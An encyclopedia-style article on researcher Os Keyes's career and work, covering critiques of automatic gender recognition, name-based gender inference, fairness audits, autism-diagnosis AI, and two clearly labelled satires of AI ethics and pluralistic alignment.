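# Os Keyes: career and research on gender, data and AI

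## Career from the Wikimedia Foundation to UMass Lowell

Os Keyes is a researcher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell who studies gender, data and AI, as well as the history of medicine for trans people. They became known for a 2018 study of software used to guess a person's gender from their face. Since then they have written satires of AI ethics and of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act on the values people intend), and a doctoral thesis on the history of research on trans patients.

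People who argue about AI cite Keyes mainly on facial recognition. Keyes objected to having software sort faces into men and women at all, while much of the debate has been about error rates and whether they differ between groups. Keyes made this case to the Washington State House of Representatives as an expert witness in 2019. According to a lecture biography from the University of Arts Linz, national, subnational and supranational legislative bodies have also cited Keyes's work. The biography doesn't name those bodies, and speakers usually supply such texts themselves, so the testimony is firmer evidence of influence.

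Keyes became known for a study of automatic gender recognition (AGR), software that assigns a gender to a person from a photograph or video. They took their doctorate in a department of human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use computing systems and how to design them. Keyes describes themself as a researcher in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how science and technology shape society and are shaped by it.

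### Wikipedia, law and data science

Keyes's career in technology began with Wikipedia. They started editing it as a volunteer in 2006, according to *User:Okeyes (WMF)*, their staff page from the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia. They wrote articles, handled deletions and patrolled other people's contributions. In October 2011 the Foundation asked them to take a newly created job as community liaison for product development, passing news and complaints between the volunteers who write the encyclopedia and the staff who build its software. Keyes did the job until late 2013, by which time the Foundation had five liaisons, and worked there as a research analyst from 2014 to 2016.

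As a liaison, Keyes worked between the people who built a system and the people affected by it, a relationship Keyes often examines in later work. They also returned to the Wikimedia projects as a critic, giving a keynote called "Questioning Wikidata" at the 2019 conference for Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia.

After leaving the Foundation, Keyes worked briefly at Rapid7, a computer security company, between 2016 and the start of their doctorate in 2017. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site that profiled Keyes in 2021, called them a former lawyer and data scientist, and the Linz biography calls them an "industry data scientist". The industry job was probably the one at Rapid7. Neither account gives dates or an employer for the legal work, so it is hard to tell where it fits in Keyes's career.

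### The doctorate at the University of Washington

In 2017 Keyes entered the doctoral programme in Human Centered Design & Engineering at the University of Washington in Seattle. The department is part of an engineering college, and many of its students build something and then test it on people. Keyes's dissertation is a work of history based on interviews and archives. Three other dissertations with the same entry date in the university's thesis collection, *Human centered design and engineering*, cover sound recognition tools for deaf and hard-of-hearing people, software for knitting and other digital fabrication, and an interactive tool that helps global health workers reflect on their practice.

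Keyes's thesis was less unusual than the others in the collection make it seem. The collection lists David Ribes as Keyes's adviser and names no other committee member. Ribes also supervised, with Charlotte Lee, an ethnographic thesis on how a group of cosmologists writes its research software. Studying how researchers work is ordinary in science and technology studies. Keyes told GeekWire that one of their role models was Susan Leigh Star, their "grand advisor", or adviser's adviser. Star was a sociologist who wrote with Geoffrey Bowker about classification systems and what happens to people who do not fit them, so Keyes's interest in software with only two categories for gender was close to her work.

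Besides writing their thesis, Keyes taught philosophy in the honours programme at Seattle University as an adjunct professor. They also worked as a biomedical archivist at the University of Washington, preparing collections for other scholars to use. They told GeekWire that if they had to choose, they would pick teaching over writing without hesitation.

The university dates Keyes's dissertation, *Trans Science*, to 2024. Some biographical accounts say Keyes finished in 2025, perhaps because the library added the thesis to its repository on 23 January of that year. The dissertation is about how trans healthcare has long been entangled with scientific studies of that care. In *Beyond Trans Archives, Beyond Trans Medicine*, an essay for the magazine *Logic(s)*, Keyes recalls choosing the subject in early 2022, more than four years into the programme, and cites growing public hostility to trans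 people and the wish for a topic that mattered. Until then, Keyes's research had been mostly about AI, and Microsoft had paid for part of it.

### The Ada Lovelace Fellowship

Keyes was in the second year of their doctorate when they won one of the first five Ada Lovelace Fellowships from Microsoft Research in 2019. The fellowship gave three years of funding to second-year doctoral students from groups underrepresented in computing, according to Microsoft Research's *Winning combination*. The other winners were Hiwot Tadese Kassa of the University of Michigan, Lydia T. Liu of the University of California, Berkeley, Divine Maloney of Clemson University and Izzy Starr of the University at Buffalo.

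Microsoft Research did not give the value of the Lovelace award in that announcement. The $42,000 annual stipend mentioned there was for a separate, older program, the Microsoft Research PhD Fellowship, which went to ten third-year students that year and also covered two years of tuition and fees.

The Lovelace fellowship supported Keyes's research on facial recognition software, according to *HCDE PhD student Os Keyes receives inaugural Ada Lovelace Fellowship* (2022), a blog's copy of the department's notice of 17 January 2019. Microsoft, which sold face-analysis software at the time, was therefore funding a student who had just published a study arguing against a whole class of such products. In 2019 Keyes also published, with Jevan Hutson and Meredith Durbin, the first of their satires of AI ethics.

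The award could be a sign that the company left its fellows free to criticise it, and nothing suggests that Keyes softened their criticism in return. One could also argue that technology companies acquire a reputation for ethics at low cost by funding their critics. Keyes knows the second argument well. With Corinne Cath, they wrote "Your Thoughts for a Penny? Capital, Complicity and AI Ethics", the opening chapter of Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues' *Economies of Virtue* (2022), a collection on the business of AI ethics. The same book reprints an essay by Rodrigo Ochigame on how large technology companies use academics to fend off regulation.

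Keyes has said less about Microsoft's own money, at least where one might expect it to come up. Their website lists the fellowship among the results of their AI work without commenting on its source. The money isn't discussed in either of the two interviews they gave in early 2021, though both mention the award.

### Bias and power

Those interviews give the plainest account of Keyes's views on AI during the fellowship years. In *Gender, power and tech*, published by the University of Washington's College of Engineering in February 2021, Keyes told Yates that developers build AI on records other people collected, for other purposes and with varying care, so a society's assumptions about race, gender and disability end up in the system. Keyes said that talking about bias really means talking about power. Hiring a wider range of engineers would help, in their view, but would not be enough,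 because it does not address who funds a system, who buys it and who profits.

Yates asked whether anyone could build an AI tool free of bias, and Keyes thought not. They argued that a model meant to do one thing for everyone will be either biased, because no developer can include data on everyone, or too general to be useful. As stated, this argument is too hasty, because statisticians often generalise from samples, and leaving some people out of the data does not by itself make a model biased. Keyes made a better argument in the same answer, that a system embodies its designers' assumptions and goes wrong where those assumptions fail. In their medical example, people assigned female at birth can have heart attacks that look nothing like the familiar pain in the left arm, so software trained on the familiar symptoms could miss them. To fix that, somebody has to notice that the assumption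 about symptoms is wrong, because more data of the same kind would not help.

Keyes's remedy was to build for particular settings. A developer serving a community of 500 people can collect data that represents them, and those people can come back and complain when something does not work, which five billion users cannot do. The argument is more about accountability than statistics. In the GeekWire profile, Keyes doubted that anyone could root bias out of technology completely and thought it more important to ask whom a system and its designers answer to. They wanted community-oriented design rather than "top-down, one-size-fits-all legislation".

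That last preference is slightly at odds with their testimony two years earlier for a state bill to stop government from using facial recognition. The two positions are compatible if one thinks that some uses of a technology are bad enough to prohibit outright and that communities should shape the rest, but this means Keyes's localism has limits. Building separately for every community of 500 is also expensive, a problem Keyes does not discuss in the interviews, and the communities with the least money are often the ones Keyes is most worried about. Keyes would presumably reply that this is a complaint about who funds technology, which was their original point. They also told GeekWire that the spread of algorithms is not inevitable. Whether a field adopts them depends on how people value that field, what infrastructure it already has and whether there is money in it, so a community can decide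 to do without them.

### Where the work appears

Keyes publishes for at least three sets of readers. The first is the HCI community, whose members publish much of their best work in conference proceedings, particularly those of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computing. Keyes's work for these readers usually offers something a designer could act on. *Speaking from Experience*, for example, a 2021 paper by Cami Rincón, Keyes and Cath, covers what trans and non-binary people need from voice-activated AI. It comes first in the list of Keyes's publications in *Os Keyes on avoiding universalism and silver bullets in tech design*, an episode of The Good Robot, a podcast about feminism and technology.

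Journals such as *Big Data & Society*, *Cultural Studies* and *Feminist Philosophy Quarterly* have a different readership, in STS and the humanities, and give Keyes more room to examine what a category like gender or disability means once it is written into software. The Linz biography lists similar projects under way during Keyes's doctoral candidacy. One looked at how the makers of facial recognition systems conceive of race, and another at disability and race in affective computing, which tries to read or simulate emotion.

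Keyes has also written shorter, more pointed pieces for *Wired*, *Vice*, *Slate* and *Logic(s)*, and *Scientific American* has published two of their articles. In one, they told the US Census Bureau to improve the way it anonymises data, because the existing methods put trans children at risk. The other, "Actually, We Should Not All Use They/Them Pronouns", replied to an essay the magazine had recently run. In the *Logic(s)* essay, which is more personal, Keyes explains how they came to the archives of trans medicine.

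Cath is a recurring co-author, and Rincón, Hutson and Durbin have each written with Keyes as well.

Keyes says their AI research has produced over a dozen journal articles and many smaller pieces. Rankless' *Os Keyes*, a statistics page based on the open index OpenAlex, lists 20 papers and 572 citations. It counts only citations from papers that have themselves been cited, so the true figure is higher. The index classifies eight of the papers under sociology and political science, seven under HCI and five under "safety research", which seems to cover those on the ethics and social effects of AI. That is a respectable record for someone who only recently finished a doctorate, though citation counts don't capture most of the effect research has in legislatures and magazines.

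### The post at UMass Lowell

Keyes then moved from Seattle to Massachusetts. A contributor page at Tech Policy Press, a website about technology and democracy, says that Keyes has a postdoctoral fellowship at UMass Lowell, in the political science department. Keyes held the post in December 2025 and apparently still did in the spring of 2026. A postdoctoral fellowship is normally a temporary research position for someone who has recently finished a doctorate, but Keyes's also involves teaching.

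Their first book, also called *Trans Science*, is under contract with the University of Washington Press. On their website, Keyes describes the work as "bookifying" the dissertation and says they are also publishing material from the research that did not fit into it. *Legally we're alright, ethically I don't know* (Keyes, 2026), a talk scheduled for 9 February 2026 at the University of Pennsylvania, was about one clinic from that history, which had treated trans patients in the late 1960s to prove that the treatment worked.

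On the website, Keyes connects AI and trans medicine, two seemingly unrelated areas, through an interest in how ideas about science and technology help to construct the world and how people might construct a better one.

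## How computing research defines gender

*The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) examines how researchers who build automatic gender recognition (AGR) software define gender, and what would happen to trans people if the software spread. It also examines whether the human-computer interaction researchers who were starting to use AGR had noticed how it defined gender. Keyes wrote the paper alone as a first-year doctoral student.

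Keyes compared the papers with what Keyes called the traditional view of gender, which holds that gender is binary (everyone is a man or a woman), immutable (nobody moves from one category to the other) and physiological (the body determines it). This view excludes trans people, whose gender differs from the one assigned to them at birth, and most of all non-binary people, who are not simply men or women. According to the sociologists Keyes cites, it also describes everyday life badly, because people judge one another's gender by posture, dress and voice, and then point to the body to justify the judgement.

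### Counting assumptions in 58 papers

Keyes did not work in pattern recognition, the field that produces AGR, so they chose its seven publication venues with the highest h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite a venue's papers. They read abstracts from each venue's full archive to find facial recognition papers that either worked on gender directly or used it as a test case for a more general technique. They found 58 papers from 1995 to 2017, 33 of them from two journals, *Pattern Recognition* and *Pattern Recognition Letters*. Four dated from 1997 to 2007 and 52 from the following ten years.

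Keyes then carried out a content analysis, which involves asking the same questions about every text in a collection and counting the answers. Keyes checked whether each paper relied, explicitly or implicitly, on each part of the traditional view. A paper counted as binary if it called gender classification a binary problem, or if its photographs were labelled only male or female and it didn't mention that anything might be missing. References to face shape as a sign of sex counted as physiological. Assumptions of immutability were harder to identify. In one paper, the researchers found a picture tagged as female and wrote that they suspected "a man in a wig". Keyes points out that they did not consider that the person might be trans.

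Keyes reported the results only as percentages. The one way of splitting 58 papers that fits them is 28 focused on gender and 30 others, which gives these counts:

| Assumption about gender | Papers focused on gender (28) | Other papers (30) | All papers (58) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 26 (92.9%) | 29 (96.7%) | 55 (94.8%) |
| Immutable | 20 (71.4%) | 22 (73.3%) | 42 (72.4%) |
| Physiological | 23 (82.1%) | 12 (40%) | 35 (60.3%) |

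The papers outside the first two counts did not discuss the point, but they had not adopted a broader idea of gender either. Some of those outside the third count relied on other outward signs, such as a goatee or lipstick.

The binary count is the most reliable, because anyone can check how many labels a dataset has. The immutability count depends more on interpretation. One paper Keyes cites as an example lists gender with age and race as "biological traits", which Keyes takes to imply that a person cannot choose to change any of them. That is a reasonable reading, but the researchers may not have thought about the grouping. Keyes coded the papers alone.

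Keyes concedes that the sample may have missed influential papers in more specialised venues, but thinks this is unlikely to matter because the results were so consistent. However, consistent results within seven venues are weak evidence about other venues. Keyes elsewhere cites two papers that included trans people in their data, and both came from outside the seven, one from a journal on information forensics and the other from a conference on identity and security. A few such papers would barely have changed the 95% figure, but they show that some researchers in the field were aware of trans people, though mainly as a difficulty for face recognition.

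For the second question, Keyes looked for HCI papers that used AGR as a research tool and found 12, all from 2014 or later. Four came from CHI, the main HCI conference, and the others from conferences on social media, hypertext and recommender systems. Nearly all studied social networks, and most used commercial software. None mentioned trans people or described the software's model of gender, and none listed that model as a limitation, even when they discussed others.

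Some of these researchers did check the software's accuracy. One team searched Twitter biographies for words such as "dad" and "wife" and compared them with the software's guesses. The guesses matched for 82% of the 2,433 users with a female term and 86% of the 2,033 with a male one. Keyes objects that even in this test, the team assumed there were only two genders.

Keyes treats the omission in the 12 papers as typical of HCI, which is a broad claim to base on a dozen studies of mostly one kind. To support this, Keyes cites earlier critiques, including a 2017 count that found only three papers focused on trans users in the history of CHI.

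### A billboard and a gate

Researchers have proposed using automatic gender recognition (AGR) on billboards, to show car ads to men and dress ads to women, and at the doors of bathrooms and changing rooms, to alert an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender walks in. Suppose both systems use the same classifier, trained on photographs each labeled male or female. The software finds the face in the camera image, compares its features with what it learned in training, and returns whichever label scores higher.

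A binary gender classifier has to return one of its two labels, however weak the evidence. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) examined what commercial services return to developers in *How Computers See Gender*. One service gave "female" a score of 0.500002 for a photograph of a young woman standing next to a statue.

If a trans man walks past the billboard and it switches to advertising dresses, the software has mislabelled him even though the correct label, "male", was available. If the training photographs included few trans men, adding more could well reduce this kind of mistake.

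More data would not remove all of the error. If 100 people's faces look much the same to the software, and 95 of them are women and five are trans men who have not taken hormones, its best guess for all of them is "female", which is right for the women and wrong for the same five trans men every time. More photographs of similar people would only increase the software's confidence in that guess, unless something else in the images distinguished the two groups.

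The software at the gate labels everyone a man or a woman, so it mislabels non-binary people whether or not it sounds the alarm. Training it on more photographs with the same two labels would not fix this. The developer could add a third label, but Keyes asks how anyone would design a system that covered every non-binary gender. Such a system would still assume that gender shows in the body.

Keyes's main objection applies even to a system that makes no mistakes. They argue that being trans means putting one's own knowledge of one's gender above what other people assign, so trans-inclusive software that assigns gender without consent is "a contradiction in terms".

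The defence that the software only estimates how a person looks to others, as strangers do all the time, works fairly well for a researcher who wants to study appearances. One service that Scheuerman and colleagues examined came close to presenting its results this way, returning "masculine" or "feminine" under the heading "gender appearance". The defence does little for the person at the gate, where the guess helps decide who gets in. An operator might ask for identity documents, which trans people in many places struggle to change, or might call the police, as people already do on trans people in bathrooms. The billboard does less damage, though Keyes cites research linking repeated misgendering to lower self-esteem and a stronger sense of stigma.

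Keyes also considers the defence that trans people are a small group and every algorithm makes some errors. Keyes answers that a system discriminates against a group when its errors fall mostly on that group, and that trans people already face such discrimination almost everywhere else.

They advise designers not to build AGR at all. A designer should first ask whether the product needs to involve gender, and then whether gender is a proxy for something more useful. The advertiser with the billboard presumably wants to find people who might buy a dress, and some advertisers had already begun to target interests or behaviour instead of gender. Researchers who need to know people's gender should ask them or use what they have said about themselves, and should state what they mean by "gender".

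### What other methods found

A review of papers cannot measure how a deployed system performs. Researchers may describe gender crudely and still build a system that is usually right, and a company's product may differ from anything in the journals. Keyes therefore called for an algorithmic audit (a test for errors or unequal results across groups) using photographs of trans people of different races.

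Scheuerman and colleagues ran a similar test the next year but did not break down the results by race. They collected 2,450 public Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven gender hashtags that people had put on their own posts, and submitted them to commercial services. Four of these, from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft, returned a gender. On average, they correctly classified 98.3% of the photographs tagged #woman, 97.6% of those tagged #man, 87.3% of those tagged #transwoman and 70.5% of those tagged #transman. A photograph tagged #transman was about 12 times as likely to be misclassified as one tagged #man.

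The score for #agender, #genderqueer and #nonbinary was necessarily zero, because no service had a label that could have been right. One genderqueer user had written in capital letters that nobody should call them "girl" or "she", but every service classified them as female.

The researchers suspected that the training data left out trans people, or at least those who do not look conventionally male or female, but they could not inspect it. They chose clear photographs of single faces, so the software would probably do worse on images from a camera above a doorway. They also saw a possible benefit in the technology, since a trans woman distressed about her body might find it affirming when software classifies her as female.

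An average error rate can hide large differences within a group. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial gender classifiers on faces balanced by gender and skin type. Error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Two existing face datasets they also examined were 79.6% and 86.2% lighter-skinned people, so the makeup of the data was an obvious possible cause.

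Buolamwini and Gebru wanted companies to build fair, transparent and accountable systems. A company could close the accuracy gap they found and still label everyone male or female, whereas Keyes wants those labels removed. The two concerns overlap for trans women of colour, and Keyes cites *Gender Shades* in arguing that these women would be in most danger from a system that can summon the police.

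For *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (2018), Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham interviewed 13 trans people by telephone about automatic gender recognition (AGR), three of whom worked in technology. All 13 had serious concerns, and none could think of a benefit to the people the software would classify. One woman thought AGR might have potential if designers could deal with the harms, but didn't believe they could at present.

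They disagreed about whether a machine's mistake would hurt more than a person's. Seven thought it would, some because you can correct a person and others because a computer seems objective. Three expected no difference. The other three thought a machine's mistake would be easier to dismiss, one because it would only reveal the designers' assumptions.

Thirteen volunteers cannot represent all trans people, and they were responding mostly to imagined situations. Their worries closely match Keyes's, including the worry about detectors on bathroom doors. The studies are not fully independent, since Scheuerman worked on both the interviews and the Instagram test, and Keyes thanks Scheuerman in their own acknowledgements. But the studies used very different methods, and the Instagram test found the errors that the interviewees feared.

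### From faces to names

Keyes returned to definitions in *You Keep Using That Word* (2021), written with Chandler May and Annabelle Carrell. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) cites it for the point that researchers often confuse a person's identity, socialisation, expression and how others perceive them. A researcher who records only "gender" has not specified which of these they measured. The answers can differ for one person. A trans woman, for example, may have been raised as a boy, and strangers may take her for a man on some days and a woman on others.

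Keyes is the last author of *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, a paper on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Researchers in that field often guess people's gender or race from their names, for example to count how many papers women write. Gautam and colleagues compared this practice with what anthropologists, sociologists and linguists know about naming. They chose their examples by hand and say they cannot estimate how common the problems are, so the paper is less of a measurement than Keyes's content analysis.

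The same name can be associated with different genders in different places. Nicola and Andrea are usually boys' names in Italy and girls' names in Germany. Many Chinese names lose any link with gender when written in the Latin alphabet. Suppose a tool finds that 60% of people called Miaoran are female. Labeling every Miaoran female would consistently mislabel the rest, but excluding them all would change who is in the study.

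The strongest figures Gautam and colleagues cite come from a 2023 study by Lockhart and colleagues, which compared name-based tools' guesses with how nearly 20,000 social science authors described themselves. Overall error rates ranged from 4.6% to 86% depending on the tool, and reached 100% for some groups. Tools that guess race were wrong 55–75% of the time for Filipino, Black, and Middle Eastern and North African people, but less than 10% of the time for white, Chinese and Korean people. Most of the people studied lived in the United States, so these figures would be a poor guide to a system used in India.

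Gautam and colleagues recommend that researchers decide first whether they are studying names or people. They accept research on what a language model associates with a name, such as *Marius* with "he", and find tests with imaginary people "marginally acceptable". They reject claims about real people's identities based on names, unless the researcher has asked those people. They also tell researchers to learn how naming works in the place and period they are studying, to consider interviews or other methods, and to ask at the end whether the project is still worth doing.

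This would make some research on discrimination harder, because researchers can't survey people who published papers in 1920. Gautam and colleagues quote one researcher who had defended name-based counts as a trade-off between the harm of misgendering and the benefit of seeing inequality. They reject that trade-off, arguing that the errors fall on people who are already marginalized.

Their rule still allows research on how people perceive names, however, and much discrimination depends on perception. An employer who rejects an application because of the name on it does so without asking how the applicant identifies. The same distinction gives a better answer than Keyes gave in 2018 to the defence that AGR judges appearances. Researchers can study how people perceive faces, provided nobody treats the result as a fact about the person in the photograph.

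### The Washington bill and the European ban

On 6 February 2019, Keyes argued against facial recognition before a committee of the Washington State House of Representatives. The committee's report on House Bill 1654 (Washington State Legislature, *HB 1654*, 2019) lists Keyes among the witnesses in support of the bill, along with Jevan Hutson and Katherine Pratt, also of the University of Washington. It lists the witness from Microsoft, which had just awarded Keyes a fellowship, as neither for nor against.

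The bill as introduced would have put a moratorium on government use of facial recognition. Legislative staff summarised the supporters' testimony as a group, so it is impossible to tell which arguments Keyes made. The supporters said that the technology was less accurate for women, people of colour and trans people, and that even an unbiased system would make people wary of speaking or moving freely in public. The second argument is closer to Keyes's published view that accuracy is not enough.

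The committee weakened the bill on 22 February. Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1654* (2019) records that it replaced the moratorium with an interim duty to follow the state's existing rules on biometric data. The amended bill also let agencies monitor public spaces with probable cause, where the original had required a warrant. Six days later a second committee removed nearly everything else, leaving a rule that police could not use a facial recognition match as their only basis for probable cause. Representative Cindy Ryu, the bill's main sponsor, declined to recommend that version. The bill then went to the House Rules Committee, and LegiScan's *WA HB1654* (2019) gives its final status as "died in committee".

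Even the stronger version might not have covered AGR, because guessing a stranger's gender falls outside its definition of facial recognition: identifying a person from their face, or analysing the face for sentiment, state of mind or likely behaviour.

Keyes also supported a campaign to ban AGR in the European Union. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, but it does not prohibit inferring gender.

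Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the feature of its face analysis service that inferred gender. Amazon kept its version but added a warning to its documentation, telling developers that the result is a prediction from appearance and does not indicate a person's gender identity. Several researchers and campaign groups had been pressing the companies by then, so crediting Keyes with either change would be a guess.

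## Satires of AI ethics and AI alignment

In 2021, Keyes told GeekWire that dangerous bias is often "a symptom of wider power imbalances" between technologists and the people subject to their systems. In another interview that year, they told Yates that developers would have to rethink some of their usual premises, such as maximising profit and getting everyone to adopt the product.

Keyes and several co-authors wrote two satires, one from 2019 and one from 2026, arguing that a developer could remove the bias from a system and leave the harm in place. Both are about companies that kill people and then improve their ethics. They look like ordinary research papers, with tables and quotations from users, but the companies, experiments and data are all invented.

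### A fairer way to kill people

In *A Mulching Proposal* (2019), Keyes, Hutson and Durbin describe a fictional company, Logan-Nolan Industries, which turns old people into a nutritious slurry ("mulching") and sells it as food. The company is short of volunteers, so it builds an algorithm that searches social media and communications data for people with few social ties. A vision system then picks out those who look over 60, and drones collect them. Focus groups dislike the idea, so the company asks academics for help.

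The academics apply fairness, accountability and transparency (FAT), three principles widely used in the late 2010s to judge whether an algorithm is ethical. A system is fair if it has no biases that lead to discrimination, accountable if it answers to the people subject to it, and transparent if people can see how and why it reaches decisions.

To check for fairness, the engineers audit the software on 900 photographs of the company's employees and their relatives, who "consented" through their employment contracts. They include trans and non-binary people, having "quickly skimmed" *The Misgendering Machines*. The software selects white cisgender men (men who are not trans) far more often than anyone else. The engineers respond as a real team might, by collecting data on 3,000 more people, particularly women, trans people and people of colour, and adding it to the model.

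| Share selected for mulching (invented data) | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| White cisgender men | 44.6% | 44.6% |
| White non-binary people | 1.1% | 41.2% |
| Latino cisgender men | 16.9% | 56.9% |
| Native American trans women | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| Simple average of all 30 groups | 9.0% | 49.6% |
| Gap between highest and lowest group | 43.9 points | 15.7 points |

After the fix, the groups are much more equal, but many more people die. If each of the 30 groups had 1,000 members, the company would have selected about 2,700 people before the fix and about 14,900 after it. White cisgender men, the supposed victims of the bias, gain nothing. They go from the most-selected group to the fourth least-selected only because the rates for nearly all the other groups rise above theirs. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means making people more equal by making some worse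 off and nobody better off.

The academics in the story also measure the wrong thing, which the authors may have intended. They set out to check whether the software's mistakes fall evenly across groups, but nobody in the story asks what a correct selection would be, and the academics report only how often the software selects each group. A system can select the same share of every group and still make most of its mistakes about one of them.

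Accountability comes in two stages. The drone gives its target ten seconds to object, and anyone who objects speaks to a customer service operator, who can reverse the decision. Afterwards, the company sends the family the serial numbers of any products containing their relative and allows 30 days for an appeal. If the appeal succeeds, the family can have another old person of at least equal "wholesomeness" at a discount. For transparency, the drone lists the variables behind the decision, including the number of birthday cards received, and the company puts up warning signs. The company also promises not to sue outside auditors and opens a website where people can test the model on their own photographs, which gives it more data.

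Near its end, "A Mulching Proposal" raises the obvious objection that its fictional academics treated every moral problem as a fault in the implementation, when the trouble was that "they're making people into sausage". By collaborating, the academics also gave the company the approval of science. They dismiss the objection, since accepting it would mean that fairness, accountability and transparency (FAT) were not enough.

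### What the joke proves about audits

One counterexample is enough to show that a system can be fair, accountable and transparent and still be monstrous. Someone who treats these principles as minimum requirements can accept the whole story and still reject mulching. The satire is aimed at people who treat meeting them as sufficient, and its invented data can't show how many researchers or companies do that.

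Real audits have had mixed results. After Buolamwini and Gebru published *Gender Shades*, the companies they had tested released new versions that made fewer errors on darker-skinned women. Those women benefited if they wanted the software to recognise them correctly, but better recognition does not help someone the police are tracking. More representative data helps a group only if the system does something good for that group, which is why the satire's joke about the extra 3,000 people works. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, makes a similar criticism seriously, warning that audits can entrench the industry's power and draw attention away from structural remedies, while leaving much of the work to those with the fewest resources.

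Keyes was more generous in *What Is the Point of Fairness?* (2019), written with Cynthia Bennett for a workshop on AI fairness for disabled people. Keyes and Bennett accepted that applying a principle of fairness is better than doing nothing, but argued that it does not prevent the harms a technology makes possible. They preferred a standard of justice, which can include withholding a system. A fairness workshop accepted the paper, which suggests that the field was more open to this question than the academics in the satire are.

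### When a complaint doesn't count

The ten-second appeal relies on the assumption that the company will listen, but in *Automating autism*, Keyes (2020) considered people whose answers developers may not regard as knowledge. Keyes collected 82 papers on using machine learning to diagnose autism, by following citations from papers that mentioned both subjects. Many of the researchers hoped to replace diagnostic conversations, which they considered slow and subjective, with software that tracks eye movements, gait or voice. Keyes compared these papers with the publicity and press coverage of Daivergent, a company that hires autistic people to label data for AI.

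In both, Keyes found autistic people described as unable to understand others or themselves. One research team called the parents "participants" in a study whose data covered autistic people up to age 17. Another designed its app for parents, carers and health professionals but not for people who wanted to assess themselves. With one exception, only non-autistic people spoke in Daivergent's materials. The founders based their claims about what autistic people enjoy on having autistic relatives, and the coverage praised autistic workers for repeating the same task for months without getting bored.

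Keyes argues that FAT cannot fix this, because each principle depends on developers recognising the injured party as a person with something to say. Accountability, for instance, means answering to people and talking with them. A developer who thinks autistic people can't know their own minds will discount an autistic person's objection to a diagnosis, however good the appeals process is.

This criticism goes deeper than the one in *A Mulching Proposal* because it explains how the principles could fail even when people apply them sincerely. The evidence about the research is weaker. Keyes quotes telling examples but does not count how many of the 82 papers contain such descriptions. It is also ordinary medical practice for a parent to answer for a toddler. Keyes infers that the same portrayal is probably common across AI because it appears in two very different settings, but two cases are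 not enough to establish this. They also don't examine whether the software diagnoses autism accurately, or whether an earlier diagnosis would help anyone.

Keyes offers no replacement for FAT, because they doubt that any universal scheme would include everyone. They suggest starting from care ethics, which treats all people as dependent on others. In *Condition Critical*, a Real Life magazine essay on the politics of the same tools, Keyes argues that the definition of a condition is already in dispute, so developers who automate its diagnosis take a side in a struggle over care, whether they mean to or not.

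### A real audit

Two years later, Keyes reported on an audit of their own, done with Jeanie Austin of the San Francisco Public Library. In *Feeling fixes*, Keyes and Austin (2022) investigated the HRT Transgender Dataset, which contained over a million images of 38 trans people. Researchers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington had taken the images from YouTube videos in which people recorded the effects of hormone therapy, often to help others. The researchers wanted facial recognition to keep identifying people whose faces had changed. Microsoft's fellowship supported Keyes's work on both this paper and the one on autism.

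A public records request produced about 90 emails. The research team had said publicly that the videos carried licences allowing reuse, that it gave other researchers only links, and that it stopped doing so in 2014. Keyes and Austin could not find any video with such a licence. They found that the team was still granting access years after 2014, and in April 2021 they could open an online folder of complete video files without a password. The team had approved all 16 recorded requests for the data, from 15 institutions in seven countries. Few of the recipients replied to Keyes and Austin, and those who did said nobody had asked them to delete their copies.

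Keyes and Austin then looked for the people in the videos. They reconstructed 29 videos and found names, email addresses or social media accounts in 17 cases, which showed how poorly the dataset protected its subjects. They notified seven people, and none answered.

Keyes and Austin concluded that audits are "toothless" as currently conceived, though not pointless. An auditor depends on records that may no longer exist and on people in other organisations who have no duty to help, so audit rules need to bind those who reuse data as well as those who collect it. The work was also distressing. An employee who found something similar inside a company would have to hide their anger and keep working with the colleagues responsible. Proposals for internal audits often call for marginalised people to take part, and Keyes and Austin expected those people to find the work hardest and to be punished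 most for showing their distress.

Keyes and Austin wanted to "un-invent" harmful algorithms by changing organisations until nobody would think of making them. This is hard to turn into a procedure, and examining a single notorious dataset from outside gives only limited evidence about audits within companies. The case is still better evidence than the satire, and some of it supports auditing. Keyes and Austin showed that public assurances about the data were false, but they had no way to make anyone act on what they found.

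### Matching what a community wants

The mulching industry returns in *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026), by Hong, Eiger and colleagues including Keyes, Jevan Hutson and William Agnew. Its fictional company, ValueMulch, first called itself fair, accountable and transparent, then tried to build liberal values into its AI, but neither effort silenced its critics. It now adopts pluralistic alignment, research on making AI models reflect the differing values of many people or communities.

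Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of their answers. When raters disagree, the usual methods tend to average out the disagreement. *Position*, a roadmap for pluralistic alignment (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), sets out three alternatives. An "Overton" pluralistic model presents a range of reasonable answers, a steerable model takes on a particular perspective when asked, and a distributional model gives each answer as often as a given population would. If 70% of a town wanted a new road, a distributional model of that town would favour the road in about 70% of its replies.

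ValueMulch applies these ideas to choosing whom to kill. Each community gets a "constitution", a written statement of the values the model should follow. Real developers use such documents, and Hong and colleagues cite Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. ValueMulch sells templates such as "Dignity-First Mulching" and lets customers on a higher plan upload a sacred text. For customers on the top plan, it generates the constitution from surveillance and purchase history. It buys personal data from brokers and has a language model fill the gaps. When people complain about the model's choices, the company discards the complaints as outliers and replaces them with AI-generated survey answers.

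The company then compares the share of each group it kills with the share the community would prefer. The invented errors for six groups, including women, immigrants and dissidents, range from 0.00 to 0.04 across three communities. The largest is for women in community C, where the company missed its target by four percentage points. If that community wanted half its women killed, killing either 46% or 54% of them would produce this error. The table omits the targets, so readers cannot work out how many people died. The second satire is the sharper of the two because its measure of success hides the death rates. In the 2019 satire, the fictional academics at least published the rising rates.

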